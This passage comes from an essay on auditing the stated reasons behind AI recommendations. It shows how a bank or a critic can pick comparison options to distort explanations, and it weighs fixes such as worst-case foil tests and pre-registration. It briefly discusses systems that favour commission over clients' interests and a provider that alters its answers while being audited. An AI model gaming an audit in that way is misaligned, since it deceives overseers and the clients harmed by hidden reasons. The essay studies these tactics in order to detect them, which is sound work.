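A bank with a long list to report will probably summarise it, and the obvious summary is an average. Merrick and Taly's bicycle example showed that an average can hide a reason even when nobody is trying to hide one. The bank can also manipulate the average by adding funds that closely resemble a convenient foil, and a critic can do the same with a foil that makes the bank look bad:

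| Client | Foils | Average contribution of fit | Average contribution of commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B, C and D | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| First | The same, plus seven near-copies of B | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | B, C and D | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | The same, plus seven near-copies of D | 1.9 | 2.0 |

For the first client, commission contributes three times as much as fit before the bank adds the copies, but only about a quarter as much as fit afterward. A critic can't change the bank's menu, but might count several versions of D separately. For the second client, whose recommended fund did suit her best, the critic's copies make commission look slightly more important than fit.

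Reporting the spread helps if the bank uses a measure that the copies of B don't change, such as the range. Fit's contributions still range from −2 to +3 with the copies included, so a reader can see that some fund suited the client better. But the copies lower the median contribution of commission from 2 to 0. They also let the bank say that fit contributed more than commission in eight of ten comparisons, whereas without them it did so in only one of three.

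Another answer is to group similar foils and average over the groups. If B and its seven copies count as one group, the averages return to 0.67 and 2. However, the bank may be able to influence the grouping. If it found a reason to group C with B and the copies, leaving D by itself, the averages would be 1.7 for fit and 1.2 for commission. C would then be one of nine funds in its group, and the other eight would be B and its copies.

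In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose a more systematic way to share weight among near-copies. They designed it mainly for benchmarks that combine an AI model's scores on many tasks, where a few nearly identical tasks could otherwise dominate the total. The user chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula then gives each task a weight. Every task must get some weight, near-copies must get nearly equal weights, and a small change to a task must change the weights only slightly. Adding a copy must leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged.

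Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that if copies must split the original's weight exactly, almost identical options can get very different weights. Suppose a menu has one distinctive fund and three others that are almost identical. If the three are equally similar to one another, together they get half the weight, or a sixth each. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. The differences among the three funds can be arbitrarily small in both cases, so one fund can get twice the weight of another that is almost the same. The researchers therefore replace the exact-split requirement with weaker conditions, and they prove that rules satisfying these conditions exist for ordinary geometric distances.

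These weighting methods leave the choice of distance measure to the user. If the bank measures distance by fit and commission, B's copies will share their weight. If it measures distance by the countries the funds invest in, the same eight funds may count as eight different ones. Even good weights only restore the first client's original averages, 0.67 and 2, which don't show that C suited her better than A.

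### Running every defensible analysis

Scientists face a similar problem when they analyse data. They must decide which observations to exclude, how to measure each variable and which statistical model to use, and several choices are often defensible. In a multiverse analysis, they run every combination of the defensible choices and report all the results. Specification-curve analysis is similar, but it also plots the results in order of size and tests them jointly.

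In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include only analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The last condition rules out padding the set with near-identical analyses. For example, a researcher who could transform a variable using either log(*x* + 1) or log(*x* + 1.1) should include only one.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a study that had found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect went away. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 analyses. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 were statistically significant. To see how many would be significant by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all the analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffles, at least 37 analyses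 were significant. The original authors could have cited 37 analyses in their favour, and their critics nearly 1,700 against, but the whole set gave no good evidence of an effect.

The method can also support a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 analyses of data from a field experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. The CVs with those names got fewer callbacks in all 90 analyses, and the difference was significant in 85.

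Running many analyses isn't enough if they all share a questionable choice. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) examined a dispute over whether asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" makes them more likely to vote. Another team had tried to replicate the effect, reported many analyses and found no effect. According to Bryan and colleagues, all of those analyses included many overlapping control variables, which made the estimates unreliable.

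Bryan and his colleagues reran the data in 270 ways that they considered reasonable, and 137 of the results were significant. Shuffled data produced that many only 3.1% of the time. They then added 930 analyses that reflected the other team's choices, and 507 of the 1,200 total were significant. Bryan was an author of the original finding, so he and his colleagues were defending one side while deciding which analyses were reasonable. The journal has since published a correction to their paper. Their reanalysis doesn't settle whether the wording affects turnout, but it illustrates how a sceptic can run an impressive number of checks and still make a real effect seem to disappear, much as a critic of the bank could do with foils.

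### Many scores for the same model

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied multiverse analysis to the fairness of AI systems. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to exclude race as an input, gave 61,440 combinations. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, which produced about 1.7 million fairness scores.

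The score measured how much the model's error rates differed between racial groups, from 0 (no difference) to 1. The researchers varied whether they combined all minority groups, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested the model on. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they covered the whole range from 0 to 1. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 on the full test data with all groups kept separate, but another evaluation gave it a perfect 0, even though the model and its predictions hadn't changed.

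This probably overstates how much reasonable evaluators would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out, but included the option because people do it. Some groups were also so small (the smallest made up about 0.01% of the data) that a few people can easily push a group's error rate to 0 or 1. Even so, a company could report only an extremely flattering score, or a critic only an extremely damaging one. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against using the method to search for the best score.

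They also found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the design decisions that matter most. Estimates of each decision's importance from that sample correlated at 0.996 with those from the full set, but the rankings correlated at only 0.53 because the sample ordered the many minor decisions poorly. Random sampling would also be risky for foils, because only one comparison may matter. If only the comparison with C, out of 100 alternative funds, revealed the commission, a random sample of ten would miss it 90% of the time.

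A deeper difference between foils and statistical analyses is that changing the foil changes the question. The 1,728 hurricane analyses were different attempts to answer one question, so it makes sense to ask what they show as a whole. The answers to "Why A rather than B?" and "Why A rather than C?" can differ and both be right. Simonsohn and colleagues make a similar distinction within statistics. Adding a control variable can change what an estimate means, so they aim their method mainly at arbitrary choices, such as how to define an outlier. For foils, reporting every comparison is useful mainly because it stops the bank from leaving out C, and the average or majority verdict has no special authority.

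### How readers handle a long list

People seem to cope well with a few explanations. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* describes a study of 112 people who read about a loan application. Those who saw several counterfactual explanations understood the decision better and were more satisfied than those who saw one, despite the worry that the extra information would confuse people.

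Combining similar contrasts can help even more. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications. Some saw a single altered application, with an income of exactly $854, for example. Others saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the system would approve any application within all of them. On 12 questions about how the system worked, people who saw ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers and the others 5.46, and the ranges took no longer to use. People who saw single values often assumed, sometimes wrongly, that an application close to the example would be approved.

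A range works better for numbers like income than for a menu of funds. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) instead gives one shared explanation for a group of similar cases, and reports that this helped people learn how a system worked. The bank could likewise say, "A suits you better than B and seven similar funds, but C suits you better than A." This is short and leaves out nothing important, provided that the bank doesn't hide C in a group.

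None of these studies placed an awkward explanation among harmless ones. The closest evidence comes from research on American drug advertisements, which must disclose every side effect. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 people. Participants judged a drug less risky when they read about both serious and trivial side effects than when they read about the same serious ones alone.

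A list of foils could have the same effect. A client might read eight comparisons in which A suits her better, one in which both considerations favour A, and one in which C suits her better. She may then form a good impression of A, even though the bank has disclosed everything. Researchers could test this by giving some clients only the comparison with C and others all ten, then asking both groups how much commission had mattered.

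An auditor doesn't have the same difficulty, because she can have a computer search the full list for funds that suited the client better than A. The bank could therefore give her the complete list and send the client a shorter version. But if the bank chooses which comparisons the client sees, it can leave out C again.

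## Does testing the worst-case foil solve the problem?

An auditor can look directly for the awkward comparison instead of working through a complete list. She picks a consideration she suspects, such as commission, and asks which alternative would have ranked highest without it. She then checks whether the bank's stated reason still justifies its choice over that alternative.

### How the test works

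For a menu of funds, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. She names the suspect consideration and decides which foils are admissible. Here these are commission and the other funds on the menu.
2. She neutralises the consideration by removing it from every fund's score.
3. She finds the alternative with the highest remaining score, which is the worst-case foil.
4. She checks whether this foil now beats the recommended fund. If it does, the remaining considerations can't explain the recommendation.

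| Client | A without commission | Worst-case foil | Its score without commission | Winner without commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | C | 8 | C |
| Second | 9 | D | 8 | A |

"A suits you better" is true when A is compared with fund B but false when it is compared with fund C, so the bank can't use it to explain the first client's recommendation. For the second client, the worst-case foil is D, the fund the critic picked earlier to make the bank look corrupt. A still beats D without commission, so the bank's explanation holds and the charge that commission changed the recommendation fails.

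### Why one rerun can be enough

The bank's assistant scores each fund independently, meaning that a fund's points don't depend on which other funds are on the menu. In that case, a foil that would beat A without commission exists exactly when removing commission changes the recommendation. To prove this, let *n*(*F*) be the score of fund *F* without commission, and suppose there are no ties:

- If removing commission changes the recommendation from A to *F*, then *F* has the highest remaining score. So *n*(*F*) > *n*(A), and *F* is a foil that beats A.
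- If some fund *F* on the menu has *n*(*F*) > *n*(A), then A no longer has the highest score, and the assistant recommends another fund.

The auditor can therefore rerun the assistant once on the full menu with commission switched off, instead of comparing A with each rival. Finding the foil is still worthwhile, because the client learns that she missed a fund that suited her better by 2 points.

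The proof doesn't require considerations to add up within a fund. If the bank counts commission only for funds with at least 5 points for fit, removing commission still leaves scores of 6, 3, 8 and 5, so C wins.

A similar test already exists for hiring software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that sets a candidate's protected features, such as sex and race, to the values of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and flags the decision if it changes. Each decision has only one foil, since the software either advances or rejects the candidate, and the audit takes two queries per decision.

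Barach also tried ranking decisions by the protected features' share of the total attribution. On census data, this ranking did worse than chance at picking out the decisions that flipped, scoring 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the change in score reached 0.963, though it had an advantage because the same rescoring defined which decisions had flipped. Still, the attribution ranking's poor result shows why an auditor shouldn't judge a reason by its share of the attribution. A large share may change nothing for a candidate far below the threshold, and a small share can decide a close case.

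The test covers only the features that the auditor neutralises. Barach found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not achieve legal parity, because supposedly legitimate features were still correlated with protected ones. A bank could exploit this by renaming part of its commission score "partner quality". If the auditor removed only the part still called commission, C might still lose.

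### When two reasons would each have been enough

Suppose the first client's menu had contained only A and D:

| What the assistant counts | A | D | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and commission | 11 | 8 | A |
| Fit only | 6 | 5 | A |
| Commission only | 5 | 3 | A |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | tie |

The assistant still prefers A if either commission or fit is removed on its own. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was decisive, even though they were the assistant's only reasons to prefer A.

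*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same difficulty for researchers who switch off parts of a neural network to see what each part does, and recommends adding causes as well as removing them. In the fund example, the auditor could start with neither consideration and add only commission. The assistant would then choose A, which would show that commission was enough by itself.

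With many considerations, however, she may have to test them in groups. Twenty considerations have more than a million possible combinations. Mueller says that testing every combination of a network's parts isn't feasible, and suggests building up groups step by step as a compromise, which can miss some combinations.

An auditor who can see the scores can tell that commission contributed even though removing it doesn't change the winner, because A's lead over D falls from 3 points to 1. Mueller likewise notes that causes in neural networks often add up, and each then has a measurable effect. Whether that effect matters depends on the complaint. A client who wanted the better of A and D got it, but a regulator that forbids the assistant to consider commission at all would still object.

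### When the menu affects the scores

The proof fails for pairwise tests if a fund's score depends on the rest of the menu. Suppose the assistant favours compromises and adds 3 points to any fund whose fit lies between the best and the worst on the menu:

| Funds available | Commission counted? | A | B | C | D | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | yes | 14 | 8 | 9 | 11 | A |
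| All four | no | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 | A |
| A and C | yes | 11 | – | 9 | – | A |
| A and C | no | 6 | – | 8 | – | C |

An auditor who reran the assistant with only A and C would conclude that commission decided the choice. But on the client's actual menu, the bonus for compromises was enough to keep A ahead without commission. The auditor should therefore remove the effect of commission while leaving every fund in place. Even if that test shows commission wasn't decisive, the client may still have been treated badly. She got a fund that suited her less than C, and the bank could have arranged this by listing poor funds that make A look like a compromise.

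Real systems have this kind of dependence. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They measured the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival on questions where both had a real chance. Adding one option typically changed these odds by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds by more than the normal variation between runs. Padding the list to 255 options with unrelated labels typically changed them by a factor of about 2.8.

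Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence, but the model then picked the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often. An auditor could use separate questions to make pairwise tests consistent, but that procedure is less accurate and is not the one that made the decision. Rerunning the original procedure is cheap, at least for a model like this. Rajput and colleagues made nearly 300,000 calls for $6.79. The auditor would need to run each version several times, since identical calls often gave slightly different probabilities.

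### When there are too many alternatives to search

A computer can easily score 10,000 funds, but an agent that takes ten steps, with ten possible actions at each, has ten billion possible plans. If the auditor can switch off the suspect consideration, the agent's own planner can search for the best plan without it. However, the planner may examine only a small fraction of those plans, and a language model usually has no separate setting that makes it ignore commission. A search that finds no damaging foil may have missed one, so it can't certify the explanation, which would require ruling out every rival.

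Researchers have made some of these searches much more efficient. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes how fairness testers look for pairs of cases that differ only in a sensitive feature but receive different decisions. The testers change the other features of both cases together and use earlier results to guide the search towards more such pairs. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) estimates how much a model's accuracy differs between groups, choosing its queries as it goes. It reached its target error in 144 to 256 queries, while ordinary sampling took several thousand. The tests covered a locally run classifier and GPT-4.1-mini, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts.

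That saving applies to an average over many cases. A single damaging foil may have little effect on an average, so an auditor trying to explain one recommendation can't count on finding it as easily. In a related result, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) shows that an auditor can estimate unfairness accurately while several different models still fit the answers she has received. Choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify every candidate model is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper also considers a provider that alters its answers in response to the auditor's current estimate. In that case, she can't assume that the system behaves the same way with her as it does with clients.

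An auditor may also not know which consideration to suspect. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues proposes candidates itself. It cost $5,043 and found 52 hidden biases, or about $97 each. To check how much it missed, they planted 40 secret biases in a model, and the search found 34. But it can't find an influence unless a person or the language model that generates the candidates proposes it first.

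### Near-copies that make anything look decisive

So far, the foils have been funds on the menu. If the auditor may invent them, the test can count against almost any recommendation. The second client's fund A has 9 points for fit and 5 for commission. The auditor could invent a fund with 9.1 for fit and 4 for commission, which would lose to A by 14 to 13.1 but would win if commission were ignored. Whenever the assistant gives weight to commission and the recommended fund pays some, the auditor can construct such a foil by raising fit slightly and lowering commission slightly more. The unlimited test then shows only that the assistant counts commission, not that doing so left this client worse off.

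A near-copy can also make a trivial feature look decisive. If the assistant breaks ties by list order, and the critic imagines an exact copy of A just below it, the assistant chooses A rather than the copy because A comes first. List order does affect this choice, unlike the irrelevant facts in explanations that worried Kitcher and Salmon, but only because the copy removes every other difference.

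Language models show the same pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presents each pair of options twice with their positions swapped, and counts how often a model picks the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons where each option had some advantage and 42% of those where the two were equally good.

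But a feature that sounds trivial can be an important operative reason. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first-listed product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by about 35 points. People showed no significant effect. An auditor who ruled out list position as too trivial to matter would miss the main influence on many of GPT-4.1 Nano's purchases. She should instead ask how much better an alternative has to be to outweigh the feature's effect.

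Image classifiers have a more extreme version of the problem. A tiny change to a picture's pixels, which a person may not notice, can make a classifier label it differently. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* calls the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent, but argue that the change is explanatory only if it means something to people. A loan applicant can understand "You would have got the loan with €3,000 more income", but people usually can't make sense of a list of altered pixels.

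### Limits on admissible foils

The simplest limit is to allow only real options. This excludes the imaginary fund with 9.1 points for fit, but a bank could still pass the test by keeping C off the menu. The auditor therefore also has to check how the bank drew up the menu. For agents with an explicit tree of plans, Winikoff uses a rule for valid foils that sets a similar limit.

When the comparison involves altered people or pictures, the auditor could require the altered case to be plausible. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests this on handwritten digits by requiring the altered image to resemble real data. Most of the examples looked like the requested digit with this requirement, whereas most still looked like the original digit without it. Two different models also produced almost the same images under the requirement, which suggests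 that it leaves an explainer less to choose from. However, the researchers looked at only some samples and did not test the images on users.

A plausibility rule can also hide a system's discrimination. In the earlier example, the removals firm's model recommends only men who are good lifters, and no women in the population are good lifters. A rule based on those records would exclude a woman who lifts well as implausible, even though comparing her with a man who lifts well is the clearest way to show that the model rejects people because of their sex. The auditor should be able to include cases that could easily occur but are missing from the data.

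The third limit is a minimum effect on the outcome. If a foil must suit the client better by at least 1 point, the auditor can still use C for the first client, because C beats A on fit by 2 points. The imaginary fund for the second client no longer counts. But a minimum of 3 points would exclude C too, and the bank would pass. Small effects can also add up. With a 1-point minimum, a bank could pass every test by always recommending a fund 0.9 points worse than the best one, so the auditor should also check the average loss over many clients.

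The bank would prefer a narrow menu and a high minimum loss, and its critics would prefer the reverse, so neither should set the limits alone. A regulator or court is a more natural choice, but the right limit depends on the complaint. A minimum loss makes sense when the question is whether a client got a suitable fund. It makes less sense when the law forbids any use of a feature such as sex, because even a small preference for men would break that law.

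### Who should search for the foil?

The provider knows the system best but has the least reason to look for a damaging foil. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that when a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, the bank can choose among many explanations and has no incentive to pick the most revealing one. They add that testing a system's decisions directly is usually more useful than testing its explanations. The worst-case foil test does this, because the auditor reruns the decision instead of relying on the bank's account of it.

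The affected person has a strong motive to search but may not know that C exists. European law gives her some help. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes its ruling on a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This could let an authority search on her behalf. But if the company chooses which data changes to describe to her, it can still leave out the most damaging one.

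When American courts check whether prosecutors have excluded jurors because of race, they let the opposing party look for the comparison. A prosecutor whose choices look suspicious must give a race-neutral reason for each exclusion. The defence may then argue that the reason is a pretext, usually by finding a white juror who had the trait given as the reason but whom the prosecutor kept. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had excluded 91% of the eligible black jurors, but the US Supreme Court found side-by-side comparisons of individual jurors more powerful than the statistics.

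*Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) concerned a Mississippi murder trial in which the prosecutor excluded four of five potential black jurors. The prosecutor's reasons were that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth, like the defendant, was young, unmarried and a father. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral without letting the defence challenge it. The defence later argued that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in similar family and social circumstances. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the state's highest court had unreasonably found that the defendant had given up the right to argue this, but it did not decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were pretexts.

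The trial judge's check is like an audit that confirms that A suits the client better than B and then stops. A stated reason can be true of an excluded juror and still fail to explain why the prosecutor kept someone else. Letting the defence search for a comparison that shows this gives the job to the side with the most to gain from finding one. The defence also has a reason to overstate weak comparisons, so the prosecutor can respond and a judge decides.

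The defence can see which jurors the prosecutor kept, but a bank's client can't see the assistant's scores and perhaps can't even see which funds were available. An auditor could give the client's representative a list of the available funds and rerun the assistant to test any foil the representative proposes. The bank could object that a proposed fund had closed to new investors or that the client wasn't eligible for it. If a representative of the second client proposed D, the bank wouldn't need to object, because the assistant would still recommend A with commission switched off.

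## Does fixing the comparisons in advance solve the problem?

If each side looks for foils after the assistant has made its recommendation, each can keep searching until it finds one that helps its case. An alternative is to settle the comparisons before anyone knows what they will show. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial, stating publicly what they will measure before they have results. Hinns and colleagues, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend declaring random seeds in advance, and an auditor could treat foils the same way.

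A bank that fixes its foils in advance can't base them on results it has seen, but it may know its own system well enough to guess the results. If all the funds from one partner company pay the same commission, the bank could propose comparing each recommended fund with another from that partner. So it matters who chooses the foils as well as when.

### What a pre-registered contrast set contains

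To pre-register a contrast set, someone places it in a dated public record before running the tests. For the bank's fund assistant, the record might look like this:

| Item | What the protocol states |
|---|---|
| Claim | Commission changes fewer than 1% of the assistant's recommendations |
| System | The version that the bank froze on 1 March, with its settings |
| Menu | Every fund the client was eligible to buy, including any that an earlier filter removed |
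| Foil | The highest-ranked fund, other than the recommended one, once commission is neutralised |
| Replacement value | 5 points of commission for every fund |
| Sample | 3,000 recommendations from the previous quarter, drawn at random |
| Random seed | A number that the bank and the auditor generate together after the freeze |
| Threshold | The claim fails if the foil beats the recommended fund in more than 20 cases |
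| Departures | The final report dates and explains every change to the plan, and labels any comparison that someone added later |

Under this protocol, the first client counts as a case in which commission changed the recommendation. With 5 points of commission for every fund, C scores 13 and A scores 11. The second client doesn't count, because A still beats D by 14 to 13.

The test has to specify the replacement value because that value can decide whether the test works. For an assistant that only adds up points, 0 works as well as 5. But an assistant might first discard every fund with less than 3 points of commission and then rank the rest by fit. It would discard every fund and recommend nothing if they all had 0 points, but would keep them all and recommend C if they all had 5.

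The parties have to choose the threshold and the sample size together. If the auditor sampled only 300 recommendations and allowed no changes, a bank whose true rate was 1% would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but a bank whose true rate was 0.5%, well within the claim, would fail 78% of the time. With 3,000 cases and up to 20 changes allowed, the bank at 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time and the bank at 1% less than 4%. If the parties could set the threshold after seeing the results, a bank with 25 changes would ask for a limit of 30, and a critic who had found 15 would ask for 10.

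A critic can register an accusation in the same way. If she later notices that A beats D mainly because of commission, she can still report it, but readers will know she found that comparison after seeing the results.

### How drug companies chose their comparisons

Drug trials show what can happen when an interested party chooses the comparison. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two doctors read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials without knowing who had paid for them or which drug was which. In 27 of the 30, the drug they judged to be favoured was the sponsor's. When rival manufacturers had each funded trials of the same two drugs, the winner usually depended on which company had paid.

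A sponsor could get such a result without misreporting anything. Heres and colleagues suspected that some sponsors had given the rival drug at a poor dose. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors used higher doses, allowing up to 12 mg in several trials. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. The dose is part of the replacement value, so taking a new drug rather than 12 mg of risperidone is a different comparison from taking it rather than 4 mg, even though the two drugs are the same.

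Heres and colleagues couldn't show that doses had caused the results. They described most of the problems as subtle, and did not think sponsors had set out to mislead. A sponsor's drug may also win because it is better. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. It found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. Only one of the three victories in Heres's title, quetiapine's over olanzapine, conflicts with the pooled evidence.

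Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs that had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, which increased its measured advantage by about half.

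Doses don't seem to explain this gap. It stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 when Oostrom compared trials that used the same drugs at the same dose, including when the analysis also matched patients by age, sex and severity of illness. Withheld results explain more of it. Adding the known unpublished trials reduced the gap by 20%, and assuming that many similar trials remained hidden reduced it by 50% to 90%. The second estimate is rough because it depends on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

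Oostrom also found that companies tend to compare their drugs with weaker ones. The 0.17 gap doesn't include this effect, because it is a difference between trials of the same drugs. A public register can help reveal that a company withheld a trial's result, but the company can still register a comparison with a weak rival. Heres and colleagues suggested asking the rival's manufacturer to propose the dose, or letting regulators check the plan before the trial starts. Similarly, an auditor could let the bank's critics propose some of the foils in the protocol and let the bank object to them.

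### Results before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
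| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Used a placebo for comparison | 18 | 16 |

Researchers in the later trials had to name their main outcome in advance, and in 12 of those 25 trials they found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

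But Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. They thought some other explanations were unlikely. For instance, the share of trials that used placebos barely changed, so tougher comparisons probably weren't responsible. They took more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials.

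Studies that compare trials by registration status find smaller differences. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of similar treatments within 32 meta-analyses. Treatments tended to look more effective in trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, where a value below 1 means a larger effect in those trials, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found a difference in the opposite direction among 169 acupuncture trials. Of the trials registered in advance, 58% had a significant main result, compared with 51% of the others, but chance could explain this difference too.

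Other evidence does suggest that registration helps. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) reports that results from drug trials without pre-registration jump in frequency at the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if people selected results that passed it. Oostrom found that the sponsorship gap shrank after leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. But rules and attitudes about publishing results were also changing, so Oostrom couldn't fully separate their effects from registration's. Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but by less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

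Some researchers also register late. Of the 225 registered trials that Dechartres and colleagues found, researchers registered 142 after the trial had begun, including 54 after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome. A bank could do the same by testing many foils privately and then registering the ones it liked. The registration date would not show what the bank already knew when it published its plan.

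### Whether anyone checks the plan

A registered plan is of little use unless someone compares it with the final report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. The journals had endorsed guidelines that let researchers change their planned outcomes if they disclose the changes, but 58 of the trials had discrepancies that broke these guidelines. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent the journals 58 letters of correction. The journals published 23, and two journals published none.

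In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 of the research teams. One team objected that measuring the same symptoms at several times shouldn't count as several outcomes. Goldacre's team had counted them separately, giving 21 unplanned outcomes in that trial. Another team said it had fixed its analysis before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. The guidelines still require researchers to declare changes made before unblinding, but a team that can't yet compare the treatments has much less opportunity to pick a flattering outcome.

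The COMPare figures therefore count all undeclared changes, not just those that made the results look better. Some switching seems to do so. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question, and switching favoured significant outcomes in half of the trials.

One trial had different lists of planned outcomes in its February registry entry, its June protocol and its July registry entry. A bank with several dated versions of its contrast set could likewise point to whichever one matched its report. A single public record showing every revision would easily prevent this. Foils could also be easier to check than medical outcomes. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours per trial because they had to read protocols and papers, but an auditor could write a contrast set as a file and have a program compare it with the results.

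Psychologists also depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined 27 pre-registered studies published in *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One disclosed all its departures, and nine disclosed none. These were early attempts at pre-registration, and a departure can improve a study, so the lack of disclosure is more worrying than the departures.

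Registered reports are a stricter format, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Less selection could explain much of that gap, but many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

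A workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference invited researchers to submit plans for review before they ran their experiments. But pre-registration hasn't become standard in the field, and no published audit seems to have pre-registered foils to test an AI system's stated reasons.

### When a regulator fixes the comparison

A regulator can also choose the comparisons, so that nobody has to write a new protocol for each audit. In the United States, lenders must tell applicants why they refused them credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original purpose from 1976. Legislators thought applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that a recent job change had counted against them.

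Regulation B sets out this duty in detail. Its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a credit score to find the main reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The main reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

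If the score is a simple sum, each shortfall is the factor's Shapley attribution with the sign reversed, using that group as the reference group. The two groups can point to different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a lender refuses an applicant who scored 55:

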